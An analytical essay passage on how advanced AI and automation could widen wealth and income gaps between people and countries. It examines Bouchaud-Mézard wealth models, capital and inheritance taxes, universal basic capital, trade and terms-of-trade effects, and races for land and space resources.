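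Lasting advantages are harder to contain. Suppose one family's wealth grows g percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, for example because it saves more. If g is larger than τ, the family's share of all wealth approaches 1 − τ/g, no matter how many other people there are. With a g of 2 points and a τ of 0.5%, the family ends up with 75% of all wealth. If τ is 3%, it ends up with three times the average wealth. The threshold for redistribution in this case is therefore the point where τ equals g.

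### Where the flow comes from today

Bouchaud and Mézard introduced τ to represent ordinary trade, not taxes. In their model, people spend a share of their wealth on what others produce. They conclude that encouraging trade reduces inequality, whereas in the yard-sale model trade causes it. The results differ because Bouchaud and Mézard assume that everyone sells the same amount, so rich people's spending reaches rich and poor alike.

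That roughly describes an economy in which most people live on wages. It would fit a fully automated economy badly, because the money would go to the owners of the machines, roughly in proportion to what they own. Automation could therefore remove much of today's flow toward the average even if tax policy stayed the same.

Trade also equalizes less when people deal with only a few partners. In Bouchaud and Mézard's simulations with an average of four partners per person, a handful of people hold a large fraction of all wealth if the flow is too weak, however large the population. They call this wealth condensation, and at σ = 0.2 it happens when τ is below about 0.6%. It never happens in their model if everyone trades with everyone and τ is positive. *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) also finds that concentration is harder to avoid when the number of partners is limited,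 though it uses a milder criterion, infinite variance of relative wealth.

*Far from equilibrium* (Berman, Peters and Adamou, 2016) fitted a model of this kind to data on American wealth and found that τ was positive until the 1980s and has been negative since. A negative τ means that money flows on balance from poorer people to richer ones, and then no stable distribution exists. But this τ summarizes everything that affects the wealth distribution, including wages, rents and taxes. If the rich began earning higher returns, the fitted τ would also fall, even if payments between people stayed the same.

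Even a positive τ works slowly, as the last column of the table indicates. Kasa and Lei (2017) cite a paper by Xavier Gabaix and three co-authors, who found that inequality changes too slowly in standard random-growth models to explain how fast it has risen at the top in the United States. One way to speed up the change is to let some people have persistently high growth rates. If such a lasting advantage caused the rise, the threshold matters more than the formula for pure luck.

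An economy transformed by AI might go through booms and failures much faster. If ten years' worth of investment luck happened in one year, σ² would rise tenfold. A τ of 2% would then give an exponent of only 1.1, and the richest 1% would hold 66% of wealth. Keeping the exponent at 2 would require a τ of 20% a year, so a tax rate that looks high today could be far too low in such an economy.

### Transfers that people save and transfers they spend

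A 2% annual tax on all wealth, divided equally, gives a τ of 2% if people invest what they receive. If they spend it, they live better, but their share of capital keeps falling.

A proportional wealth tax also has to return its revenue to people if it is to reduce inequality. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, a wealth tax whose revenue isn't redistributed leaves the Pareto exponent unchanged, because it shrinks all fortunes by the same percentage. If there is also an income tax whose revenue is redistributed, this wealth tax makes the distribution more unequal, because it slows growth and so reduces the income that pays for the transfers.

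Some economists prefer a flat consumption tax because it doesn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel agree that this would be the efficient choice in a simple economy with capital-driven growth, but argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a few people would still end up with all the capital. Every dollar of wealth is eventually spent, so the tax takes the same share of large and small fortunes, and the fastest-growing fortunes still outgrow the rest.

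Suppose two people both earn 20% a year on their wealth, and she spends 2% of hers each year while he spends 4% of his. The government takes half of every dollar they spend and divides the revenue equally between them, and they spend these transfers in full. Her wealth grows at 18% and his at 16%, as it would without the tax, so the ratio of their wealth grows without limit. But the ratio of their consumption levels off at 3, because his transfers grow with her wealth. He could also keep a share of the capital by saving some of each transfer. A flat consumption tax with equal transfers can therefore limit the ratio between people's living standards, but their shares of capital still depend on how much they choose to save.

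Whether that is good enough depends on why one objects to inequality. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership itself because they think it carries power. If ownership didn't matter, they argue, the state might as well hold all the capital and share out the income. They call for wealthier people to pay a larger share of their wealth in total taxes, and they consider several ways to achieve this.

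**A progressive tax on capital** is their main proposal. They prefer it to a progressive tax on consumption, which the rich could avoid by postponing their spending until a government with lower rates came to power. They admit that a capital tax would be more costly than it would be today. When growth comes from accumulation, less saving permanently slows growth. If owners pay a 2% tax entirely out of savings and the recipients spend it all, growth in Korinek and Suh's automated economy drops from 18% to 16%, and after 50 years the economy is 37% as large as it would have been without the tax.

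**Taxes on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones.** People care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and they would have spent roughly half of what they leave behind if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. With generations of 30 years, a 45% tax on every inheritance takes as much as an annual wealth tax of 2%. The government could pay out the revenue as a grant to every newborn.

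American foundations already have to spend at a minimum rate, and Trammell and Patel suggest extending this rule to individuals so that extreme savers can't outgrow everyone else. If the government confiscates any shortfall, the rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. The policy might also need a *maximum* rate, so that people at the bottom don't use up the capital that they and their heirs will live on. But a minimum rate wouldn't limit the inequality that comes from luck. If everyone has to spend the same percentage of their wealth, all fortunes grow more slowly, but the spread still increases with σ√t. The rich might also spend the money on things close to investments, such as research.

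**Taxes on natural resources.** Owners can't move land abroad or produce less of it, so taxing it does little damage. However, a tax can't take more than natural resources earn, which is about 5% of all income excluding urban land. Trammell and Patel note that the share is much higher with urban land included, but would fall back to about 5% if capital became perfectly mobile. Dividing that 5% equally would guarantee everyone 5% of the average income. In a rich economy that is a meaningful minimum income, but the other 95% of income would remain as concentrated as before.

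Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect. Governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging hard work, and people tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But successful redistribution would create a new source of divergence. If policy capped the ratio between the highest income and the median, the groups with the highest birthrates would gradually receive most of the world's income.

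### Giving people the capital itself

A government could also give everyone capital they can't sell. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital and compare it with the other main proposals. In one version, large companies transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which pays every citizen the same dividend. Citizens' holdings must not be transferable, or the poor could sell them to the rich and the old distribution would return.

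Suppose such a fund permanently holds 30% of all capital. Nobody's wealth can then fall below 30% of the average, and the richest 1% cannot hold more than about 70% of the total, however unevenly luck and saving distribute the rest. The fund's holdings also grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income shrinks relative to a growing economy unless the government keeps raising it. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby against such increases.

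They describe a basic income as neutral for inequality in itself, so that everything depends on who pays for it. This is true of the absolute gap but not of the relative gap, which shrinks when everyone receives the same sum. Funding still matters a great deal, and they reach quite different verdicts on the possible sources:

- A tax on capital, including chips and robots, continues to reduce income inequality under full automation, when nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital.
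- A "token tax" on the use of AI models works at first, because few people own the companies that provide them. It becomes irrelevant as chips and robots become scarcer than software and take over its share of income.
- A tax on consumption reduces inequality less than a tax on capital. It would also miss resources that AI systems use for purposes other than human consumption.
- Permits to build chips and robots, which the AI Futures Project proposes to auction, resemble a capital tax. They are harder to evade because companies pay before they build.
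- Energy taxes are easy to administer, since electricity meters already exist.

These judgments are qualitative. They also assume that the distribution of private capital stays constant, which makes income taxes look better because it ignores how luck or unequal saving can widen the gaps in ownership. If those gaps keep widening, a government that taxes capital income to fund a basic income has to tax an ever smaller group of owners, who may become powerful enough to stop it.

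### What a capital tax does to wages

Albrecht objects in Economic Forces that taxing capital hurts workers for as long as the economy still needs them. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they don't get it, they consume instead. Capital then becomes scarcer until its pre-tax return has risen enough to offset the tax. Wages fall because there are fewer machines per worker. Under a worldwide tax, owners could still save less, even though they couldn't avoid the tax by moving their capital elsewhere.

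The small model used earlier to test his argument about capital's share can quantify this. The elasticity of substitution is 2, capital loses 30% of its value a year, and savers require a 3% return after depreciation. Without a tax, each worker has 9.8 units of capital and earns 1.03 units of output a year. Suppose the government takes half of the return after depreciation. That return must then be 6% before tax for savers to keep 3%, so the capital stock falls to 5.2 units per worker and the wage to 0.82. The tax raises 0.15 units per worker. Even if workers receive all of it, they have 0.97, about 6% less than without the tax.

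So Albrecht is right that workers can't gain by taxing capital in this setting. But the owners' income, after tax and depreciation, falls by 47%. Both groups become poorer, while the relative gap between them shrinks considerably. Whether the tax counts as a success depends on whether one cares about that gap or about how well off each group is.

The calculation also applies only to the long run. When the government introduces the tax, the machines already exist, and workers come out ahead until enough machines have worn out. The result also depends on savers requiring a return of exactly 3%, which Albrecht treats as a benchmark and acknowledges could fail. In the model by Moll and colleagues, people still hold some capital when returns are lower, so owners would bear part of the tax. Once wages make up a negligible part of people's income, lower wages are no longer much of an argument against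 the tax, although slower growth still is.

### A simulated wealth tax

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares several taxes in a computer model of 2,000 households in which machines take over most tasks. Without a government, the Gini coefficient of wealth was about 0.63. An income tax that paid for a basic income lowered it only to 0.58, while a 2% wealth tax lowered it to about 0.15. A 1% wealth tax was enough for most of that reduction, lowering the Gini to 0.19.

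In Wossnig's model, people could respond to the tax by hiding wealth and by moving it abroad, at rates taken from empirical studies. With a 2% tax, these responses hardly changed the results. Even at 5%, only about 7.6% of household wealth was offshore, and including this wealth changed the Gini by about one point on a scale of 100.

He warns that these results depend on how the model is built. Inequality depends most on how much returns differ between households. In the version without a government, the richest 1%'s share rises from 12% to 39% when the standard deviation of returns rises from 3 to 7 percentage points. These differences have a large effect because they persist from year to year. Over long periods, persistent differences of 5 points spread wealth about as fast as luck drawn anew each year with a σ of 0.24, and the formula for the Pareto exponent uses σ squared.

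Wossnig regards the size of the tax's effect as an upper bound, because households in the model hand over shares to the state at book value, with no fall in prices and no difficulty finding buyers. The simple model is another reason for caution, since a flow of 2% a year with σ = 0.2 leads to a Gini of 0.5, far above the simulation's 0.15. The two models differ in many ways, but much of the drop in the simulation probably occurs because the state gradually acquires most of the capital. The 0.15 then measures inequality only in the capital that households still own.

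### Owners and capital abroad

Trammell and Patel expect capital flight to become a bigger problem than these simulated households suggest. Owners rarely move existing machines abroad, but they can build new ones there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, he starts reinvesting all his income in the other. At a return of 5%, he will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. Faster obsolescence speeds up the shift because owners have to replace their capital sooner. Factories that need no workers can also be built almost anywhere, even in international waters or space.

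Large countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. If capital alone produced growth, a haven that attracted enough of it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel place some hope in AI systems that could monitor agreements between countries and make commitments credible.

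If a country imports its AI, its wealth tax does not reach the AI's owners. Wossnig simulates a country like Britain whose AI belongs to a foreign company, and assumes that 25% of what the AI and the people working with it produce goes to the company as pure profit from its intellectual property. This comes to about 13% of the country's output. In the simulation, the profit leaves the country as a tax-deductible license fee, and the foreign company uses it to buy domestic capital until it owns about 69% of that capital.

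A 15% tax on robots only reduces this share to 64%, because it applies to the machines and not to the license fee. A 10% levy on AI revenue reduces the share to 51%. Taking 30% of the fee as it leaves the country and paying the money to residents reduces the share to 40%, but tax treaties usually don't allow such high rates. These ownership figures are extreme because foreigners in this version of the model can spend their profits only on the country's assets. If they bought its goods instead, the money would return to the country without giving them a larger share of its capital.

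## Trade between unequal economies

When foreigners spend their income on a country's goods instead of its assets, both sides can gain, even if one of them is better at producing everything. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which means that each side specializes in the goods it can make by giving up the least of other goods. Showing that trade also keeps the gap between rich and poor countries from widening requires stronger assumptions.

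### Both sides can gain while the ratio widens

Suppose a worker in the leading country can make 10 machines or 10 tons of food a year, while a worker in the following country can make 1 machine or 4 tons. The leader is better at both, but it gives up only 1 ton of food for each machine it makes, while the follower gives up 4. If machines trade for between 1 and 4 tons of food each, both countries gain when the leader makes machines and the follower grows food.

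The table assumes that everyone spends half their income on each good and that the leader has 100 workers. The relative gap compares living standards, measured as the square root of the product of machines and food.

| Follower's workers | Price of a machine | Leader, per worker | Follower, per worker | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | – | 5 machines, 5 tons | 0.5 machines, 2 tons | 5 |
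| 250 | 1 ton | 5 machines, 5 tons | 2 machines, 2 tons | 2.5 |
| 500 | 2 tons | 5 machines, 10 tons | 1 machine, 2 tons | 5 |
| 750 | 3 tons | 5 machines, 15 tons | 0.67 machines, 2 tons | 7.5 |

In the last row, both are better off than without trade, but the leader's workers have three times as much food as before, while the follower's workers have only a third more machines. The ratio therefore rises from 5 to 7.5. The follower's terms of trade (the price of what it sells relative to what it buys) are worse in that row because more people are selling food.

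*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) reproduces in a simulation the classical result that two countries with different production capacities together produce and consume more when they trade. This result does not determine how much each country gets.

Progress can also change the ratio in either direction. If the follower country has 500 workers and the leader's workers learn to make 20 machines a year instead of 10, the price of a machine falls from 2 tons to 1. Workers in both countries then get twice as many machines, and the ratio stays at 5, even though only the leader has improved. Without trade, the ratio would have risen to 7.1.

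If the leader instead improves at growing food, from 10 tons per worker to 40, each country gives up 4 tons of food to make a machine, so neither gains from trade any more. The follower's workers are back to half a machine each, and the ratio rises to 10. In this example, trade can't leave the follower worse off than it would be without trade, but the leader's progress can take away the follower's gains from it.

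*What will AI do to global inequality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds both mutual gain and divergence in a standard trade model. The North has many skilled workers and the South many unskilled ones, and trade equalizes the wages of workers with the same skills. AI replaces skilled workers, which reduces the extra pay they earn and brings average wages in the North and South closer together. The South probably becomes richer in absolute terms too. But the overall gap grows because the model assumes that the North owns 80% of the AI and therefore gets most of the income from it.

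Suppose 80% of people live in the South, everyone earns the same wage, and the South owns 20% of the AI. If AI earns as much as all workers combined, the average Northerner has four times the income of the average Southerner. As AI income becomes much larger than wages, the ratio approaches 16. In the essay's model, the South would have to own about two thirds of the AI to keep the gap from growing, but it currently owns only a few percent.

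The essay's model has no growth or saving, and it attributes all of today's gap between North and South to skills, which explain only about half of it. The essay also acknowledges that competition could push the price of AI down to the cost of running it, in which case users would get most of the benefit, wherever they live.

### How export prices can tie growth rates together

Trade can still limit the ratio under some conditions. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) models countries whose output is proportional to their capital, so nothing inside a country slows its accumulation of capital. Without trade, countries with different saving rates would grow at different rates forever.

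In their model, however, each country makes its own distinct products, and everyone uses the products of all countries. A country that accumulates capital faster than the others supplies more of its products to the world market, so their price falls. Its capital then earns less, and accumulation slows. The other countries' products become relatively scarce, which raises the return on capital there.

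A simple version has two countries that trade everything they produce. Let x be the quantity a country produces and p its price. Relative prices are

p1/p2 = (x1/x2)^(−1/ε),

where ε measures how easily buyers switch between the two countries' goods. At ε = 3, a country that raises its relative output by 10% has to accept a price about 3% lower.

If a country saves a share s of its income, its growth rate is proportional to s·p, because the price determines how many machines its output can buy. Growth rates are therefore equal when s1·p1 = s2·p2. If the leader saves 20% more than the follower, for example 24% of income instead of 20%, this happens when its goods are 17% cheaper. The price equation then gives x1/x2 = (s1/s2)^ε. Multiplying by the price ratio gives the ratio of incomes:

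(s1/s2)^(ε−1).

The next table assumes that the two countries start with the same capital and would grow at 6% and 5% a year in isolation.

| How easily buyers switch | Income ratio after 100 years | After 500 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 3 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| ε = 10 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Identical goods | 2.7 | 148 | none |

At ε = 3, both countries eventually grow at about 7.8% a year, faster than either would alone, because each can also use products it doesn't make. If the goods are identical, extra output from one country doesn't lower its relative price, and the ratio grows as it would without trade.

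In Acemoglu and Ventura's full model, countries export only a share τ of their income, and the exponent becomes (ε − 1)/τ. Any amount of trade gives all countries the same long-run growth rate, but the ratio between their incomes can still be very large in the long run. At ε = 2.6, a country that saves 20% more than another ends up 1.3 times as rich if it exports all its income, 2.6 times if it exports 30%, and 18 times if it exports 10%.

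The model also rules out investment abroad. If savers could buy capital in each other's countries, they would all earn the same return, and those who saved more would again pull ahead without limit. The ratio of the two countries' output could then stay fixed while their citizens' wealth diverged.

### Do export prices really fall?

The spread of incomes between countries was about the same in 1990 as in 1960, which led Acemoglu and Ventura to look for a force that keeps it stable. Copying and diminishing returns could also explain the stability, so they tested the price effect directly, using data on 79 countries from 1965 to 1985.

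Acemoglu and Ventura found that when capital accumulation made a country grow one percentage point faster, its terms of trade worsened by about 0.6 points a year, which implies an ε of about 2.6. To isolate this kind of growth, they used the fact that countries that were poor for their levels of schooling and life expectancy, such as South Korea and Thailand, tend to grow faster as they build up capital. Fast-growing countries overall did not have worse terms of trade than slow-growing ones, but better technology or rising demand for a country's products can raise its income and its export prices at the same time, which would hide the effect of accumulation.

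This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.27. The 95% interval corresponds to ε between about 1.9 and 14. With exports at 30% of income, a country that saves 20% more would end up 1.7 times as rich at the low end of that range and about 3,000 times as rich at the high end. Without the five oil exporters in the sample, the estimate is similar but no longer significant at the 5% level. Acemoglu and Ventura themselves urge caution because the sample is small and other factors could explain the result.

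There is some evidence that the price effect exists, but that evidence is far too weak to show that trade alone would keep the ratio at a tolerable level.

### What would poorer countries sell?

The price effect helps only followers that sell something the leader doesn't make just as well. Today their advantage often comes from cheap labor, and automation may take it away. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* goes further, claiming that AI is destroying comparative advantage as a route to growth.

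Comparative advantage exists as long as relative costs differ between countries, even if one country is at least a thousand times better at everything. But the gains from trade shrink as relative costs converge, as they did when the leader in the first example learned to grow 40 tons of food. If the same robots can sew shirts and answer phones everywhere, relative costs could become very similar.

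Automation could also weaken the price effect by making it easier to introduce new products. A fast-growing country can avoid pushing down its export prices if it adds products instead of making more of the old ones. In one version of Acemoglu and Ventura's model, countries choose how many products to make, and each new product needs a worker to run its production. Wages rise with income, so adding a product becomes more expensive as a country gets richer, and the number of products it makes stays constant. If a robot could do that worker's job, the cost of adding a product might no longer rise with income. The leader could then add products as fast as it accumulated capital, and its export prices might not fall at all.

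Natural resources are harder to replace with robots, but buyers can easily switch between suppliers of the same metal or fuel. Poor countries could also sell products that people value because of where they come from, such as vacations or traditional crafts. These products are distinct in the way the model requires, though demand for them may be small.

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI will affect incomes in the OECD and G20 countries over the next ten years. It uses a 45-industry model in which AI lowers export prices. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual income growth in the OECD countries. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in the Latin American and the Central and Eastern European members.

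A country that adopted no AI while everyone else did would benefit from cheaper imports, but its exporters would lose business to foreign competitors. Filippucci and colleagues conclude that AI will probably widen income gaps between countries, because richer countries adopt more of it and rely more on industries such as finance, where AI is most useful. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even the country with the smallest gain in productivity growth would gain about 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.1.

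The effect on ratios is modest. If one country spent ten years at the top of the central range and another spent them at the bottom, the income ratio between them would widen by about 9%. But the model takes each country's productivity gains as given, so it can't show whether falling export prices would eventually slow the leaders down.

### When the trading bloc is what grows

If growth is superexponential, the price effect has to be stronger to keep the leader from pulling further ahead. Suppose the growth law dx/dt = a·x^φ applies to the value of each country's output at world prices, because a richer country can buy more of the inputs to growth. The leader then grows faster than the follower whenever φ is above ε/(ε − 1). Trade closes the gap for φ below 1.5 when ε = 3, but only for φ below 1.11 when ε = 10.

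*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leading and a following bloc that compete in advanced AI. Whether the gap between them closes or keeps widening depends on the strength of feedback loops, such as reinvesting AI income in more hardware. The model has only one good, so the price effect cannot arise, and Sytsma acknowledges that trade in goods might amplify or dampen the gap.

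In an article for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson argues that if Britain and America trade extensively, growth depends on the size of their combined economy. Bigger trading blocs, rather than bigger countries, then grow faster.

The United States produces about 25% of world output. Suppose it stopped trading while the countries producing the other 75% formed a bloc, and both economies followed the hyperbolic equation from earlier, with φ = 2. By the time the bloc reached its singularity, American output would have grown by only 50%. To outgrow everyone else in this model, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output.

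A narrow majority wins very slowly, as the table shows for φ = 2.

| Leader's share at the start | Growth in leader's output before its share reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold |

Davidson thinks a country could pass the threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States' share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

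The 50% figure applies if everyone has equally good AI and the rest of the world stays united. If the leader's technology made it grow twice as fast as an equally large rival, a third of world output would be enough at φ = 2. If the other countries didn't trade with each other, the largest country could win with even less.

### The cost of leaving

No country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and Davidson imagines how much the United States would have to rediscover before it could replace them. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Because the fall would be proportional, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%.

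This relies on both sides losing the same percentage. If the leader's output fell to a third while the rest of the world's fell only to a half, the leader would give up its lead and the two would be equal. The rest of the world might lose less because it includes more countries, and so probably more of the specialized suppliers.

Davidson argues that even a large loss might not matter for long. An economy cut to a third of its size would recover in 19 months if it doubled every year, and in 11 days if it doubled every week. Recovery takes longer if the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, because the cut also slows growth. At φ = 2, an economy that was doubling every year before the cut would need almost three years to recover.

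The leader could also decouple gradually, building its own versions of foreign products before it stops buying them. Its output would then never fall, though it would grow more slowly than with full trade. Davidson finds this especially plausible.

Or the leader might only have to threaten to leave. A leader that can outgrow the rest of the world on its own could refuse any deal that would let the others keep up. In the discussion below the Forethought article, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a company with superintelligent AI could buy ASML or pay ASML's suppliers to work for the company instead. Davidson replies that this would take many months, and that ASML could wait for a second company to develop similar AI and trade with that one. The leader's bargaining power therefore depends on how long it expects to be the only one with such AI.

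Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that a huge economic lead would let a country dominate others. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons protect both countries from American control. Davidson agrees that his article should have addressed this, but expects that a country with a large enough lead would eventually develop technology that could disable a rival's nuclear forces.

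### Could the winners split again?

A majority that outgrows everyone else might later split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can form a new bloc and outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody forms the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons why they might start anyway. They might accept the risk, as coup leaders do even though one coup makes another against them more likely. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the bloc, with no similar cause to unite a smaller group within it. AI might let the members make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country whose government can stop part of its economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing.

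A commenter on the article questions the last reason, arguing that a government's power over its richest citizens rests on the rest of the population. If a few owners of AI have nearly all the wealth, it is unclear what would stop them from choosing a smaller group. A small group would also coordinate and keep its technology secret more easily.

But each split makes it harder to do without the people left behind. Half the world may be able to replace the products it used to import, but a few companies within one country would probably find that much harder. Unless AI makes small groups nearly self-sufficient, the splitting could stop long before it reaches a single owner.

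### Does trade hold the leader back?

Some people doubt that anyone could keep growing much faster than the world economy, because trade speeds up growth but also shares the gains with trading partners. A small country can grow quickly by selling to a large world market, but a country that already makes up half the world economy has fewer customers relative to its size.

Suppose each year of trade adds 5 units to the output of both sides. If the leader has 10 and the rest of the world 90, the leader grows by 50% and the rest by 6%. If the leader has 60 and the rest 40, the leader grows by 8% and the rest by 13%. The threshold is half of world output, as in Davidson's model, but a country above it grows more slowly than the rest of the world here and faster in Davidson's model.

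Both effects can operate at once. Suppose each side grows on its own according to the law with φ = 2, and trade adds the same amount T to each side's output every year. The leader's percentage growth rate then exceeds the follower's by

(x1 − x2)·(a − T/(x1·x2)).

The leader pulls ahead if T is smaller than a·x1·x2. With outputs of 60 and 40 and a = 0.001, the leader grows by 3.6 units a year on its own and the follower by 1.6. To keep the ratio of their outputs constant, trade has to add another 2.4 units to each side, almost half of world growth. As both economies grow, T must rise in proportion to the product of their outputs, or the leader will eventually pull ahead.

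Trade may well be that important today, when no country can make advanced chips alone. It would matter less if robots could make nearly everything in one place.

The two sides may also gain unequally. If each gained in proportion to its size, trade by itself would not change the ratio between them. But a single seller of advanced AI might keep most of the gains. Even with several competing sellers, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to coordinate well enough to keep most of the gains for their owners.

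The leader can use trade to become self-sufficient. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a company sells popular products to the rest of the world and spends the money on raw materials and labor to build robots that can make more robots. Once it has enough of them, it no longer needs customers. Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of such capital would need about nine doublings to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If rivals matched its AI after nine months, the robots would have to double every month to do this in time. He would still bet against a company overtaking the rest of the world this way, but finds it more plausible than he used to.

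## Limited and unclaimed resources

The company in Davidson's calculation has to double its $1 trillion of physical capital about nine times in nine months to overtake the rest of the world. It has to build this capital because it couldn't buy enough, even spending $1 trillion a year.

In the Forethought article, Davidson gives several reasons why this is unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and its government would have strong national security reasons to step in, since factories that build robots can also build weapons. He also expected physical capital to double about once a year after AI reaches human level. At that speed, $1 trillion grows to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would have to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. He later decided that the relevant AI is the far more capable AI that would exist just after a software intelligence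 explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

Each doubling takes twice as much metal, energy and land as the one before. Even much slower growth eventually reaches a physical limit, and the gap between leader and follower then depends on who owns the scarce resources.

### Separate ceilings and a shared stock

Suppose an agent's growth slows down as it approaches a ceiling K:

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K).

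The leader starts at 10 and the follower at 1, with g = 0.05. In the first case, each has its own ceiling of 1,000. In the second, both draw on a single stock of 1,000 and keep whatever they take, so x1 + x2 replaces x in the brackets.

| Year | Absolute gap, separate ceilings | Relative gap, separate ceilings | Absolute gap, shared stock | Relative gap, shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
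| 50 | 98 | 9.1 | 98 | 10 |
| 100 | 471 | 4.6 | 510 | 10 |
| 150 | 304 | 1.5 | 779 | 10 |
| 200 | 39 | 1.04 | 815 | 10 |

The follower catches up when each party has a separate ceiling, because the leader slows down first. When they draw on a shared stock instead, scarcity lowers both growth rates by the same percentage, so the ratio between them never changes. Growth stops when the leader has 909 and the follower 91. The two cases look almost the same for the first 50 years.

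The limits of technology resemble separate ceilings, because one country's knowledge doesn't use up another's. Land and minerals are a shared stock.

A shared stock also turns temporary differences in growth rates into permanent differences in holdings. If two agents both start at 1 but one grows at 7% and the other at 5% while resources are plentiful, the faster one ends up with 87% of a stock of 1,000. With a stock of one million, it ends up with 98%, because it has longer to pull ahead before the stock runs out.

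The final shares last only as long as owners keep what they have, so ownership can keep concentrating after growth has stopped if some owners are more patient than others.

### Land and minerals on Earth

Owning natural resources currently matters little for the distribution of world income. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) put natural resources' share of global income at less than 5%, counting fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. That share has shown no trend for half a century, even though the world's population doubled. They consider this strong evidence that the share will not grow substantially.

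Their argument assumes that the future population stays close to the range of past experience. Robots that build robots could take the economy far outside that range. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the share may stay low for a long time, but will presumably rise to 100% if people approach the limits of technology and fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

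How soon this happens depends on how easily capital can replace natural resources. Suppose a fully automated economy starts with a resource share of 5% and accumulates 100 times as much capital on the same land. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the resource share rises to 84%. With an elasticity of 1 it stays at 5%, and with an elasticity of 2 it falls to 0.5%. The flat share of the last 50 years fits an elasticity of 1, but it also fits a lower one if better technology kept getting more out of each acre and each ton of ore.

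A rising share would favor whoever owns the resources at the time. Suppose a follower country has 10% of all capital but 80% of natural resources, and the leader has the rest. The table shows the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's, first if the follower's citizens own all of their country's resources, and then if investors from the leading country own half of them.

| Resource share of income | Follower owns all its resources | Leader owns half of them |
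|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The follower ends up four times as rich as the leader in the first case but never catches up in the second. The second case is realistic for some countries, since foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel. Some resource-rich countries already benefit from automation. For example, American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil.

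Some land that could become valuable is still cheap. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres. Anyone with capital can buy such land before it becomes scarce, and the richest can buy the most. If many investors expect the scarcity, they bid up the price early, and the gain goes to the current owners.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

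A follower's advantage in land on Earth would hardly matter if another country expanded beyond Earth and took the solar system's resources for itself. That country would control more than 99.9% of all resources. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches our planet. Capturing all of it could raise output a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, if there were enough raw materials.

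He describes two ways this could affect the gap. First, it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given the United States 90% of world output. Without new resources, it eventually reaches the limits of technology, the other countries catch up, and its lead disappears. But if each country claims resources in space in proportion to its output while the lead lasts, the United States keeps 90% of them after the others have caught up in technology. In terms of the two cases above, the countries then divide a shared stock instead of each growing toward a separate ceiling.

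The second possibility is that the race for resources makes the lead larger. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the new resources, a relative gap of 1.5, or more than 90%, a relative gap of more than 9. He suggests that other countries might resist if they expected the leader to dominate them afterwards, which would make a proportional split more likely. But the leader might be able to make a binding promise to respect their sovereignty, and moving first might give it an advantage.

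Under the shared-stock equation, timing could matter more than output. Suppose both sides claim resources with machines that copy themselves equally fast, and the leader starts with 1.5 times as many. If both start at the same time, the leader gets 60%. To get 90%, it needs a ratio six times larger, which requires a head start of 2.6 doublings. That is 2.6 years if the machines double every year and 11 weeks if they double every month. A follower may not enter a race it expects to lose. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that when ownership goes to whoever takes possession first, two equally matched rivals waste effort racing each other, while someone who knows that the other is faster doesn't compete.

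One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever first starts a Dyson swarm (a cloud of solar collectors around the sun) would probably gain a decisive advantage, unless advanced AI has already decided the competition. Another comment raises the question of whether settling the solar system adds any first-mover advantage of its own. If growth on Earth already gives one country nearly all of world output, settling space only makes that country's dominance permanent.

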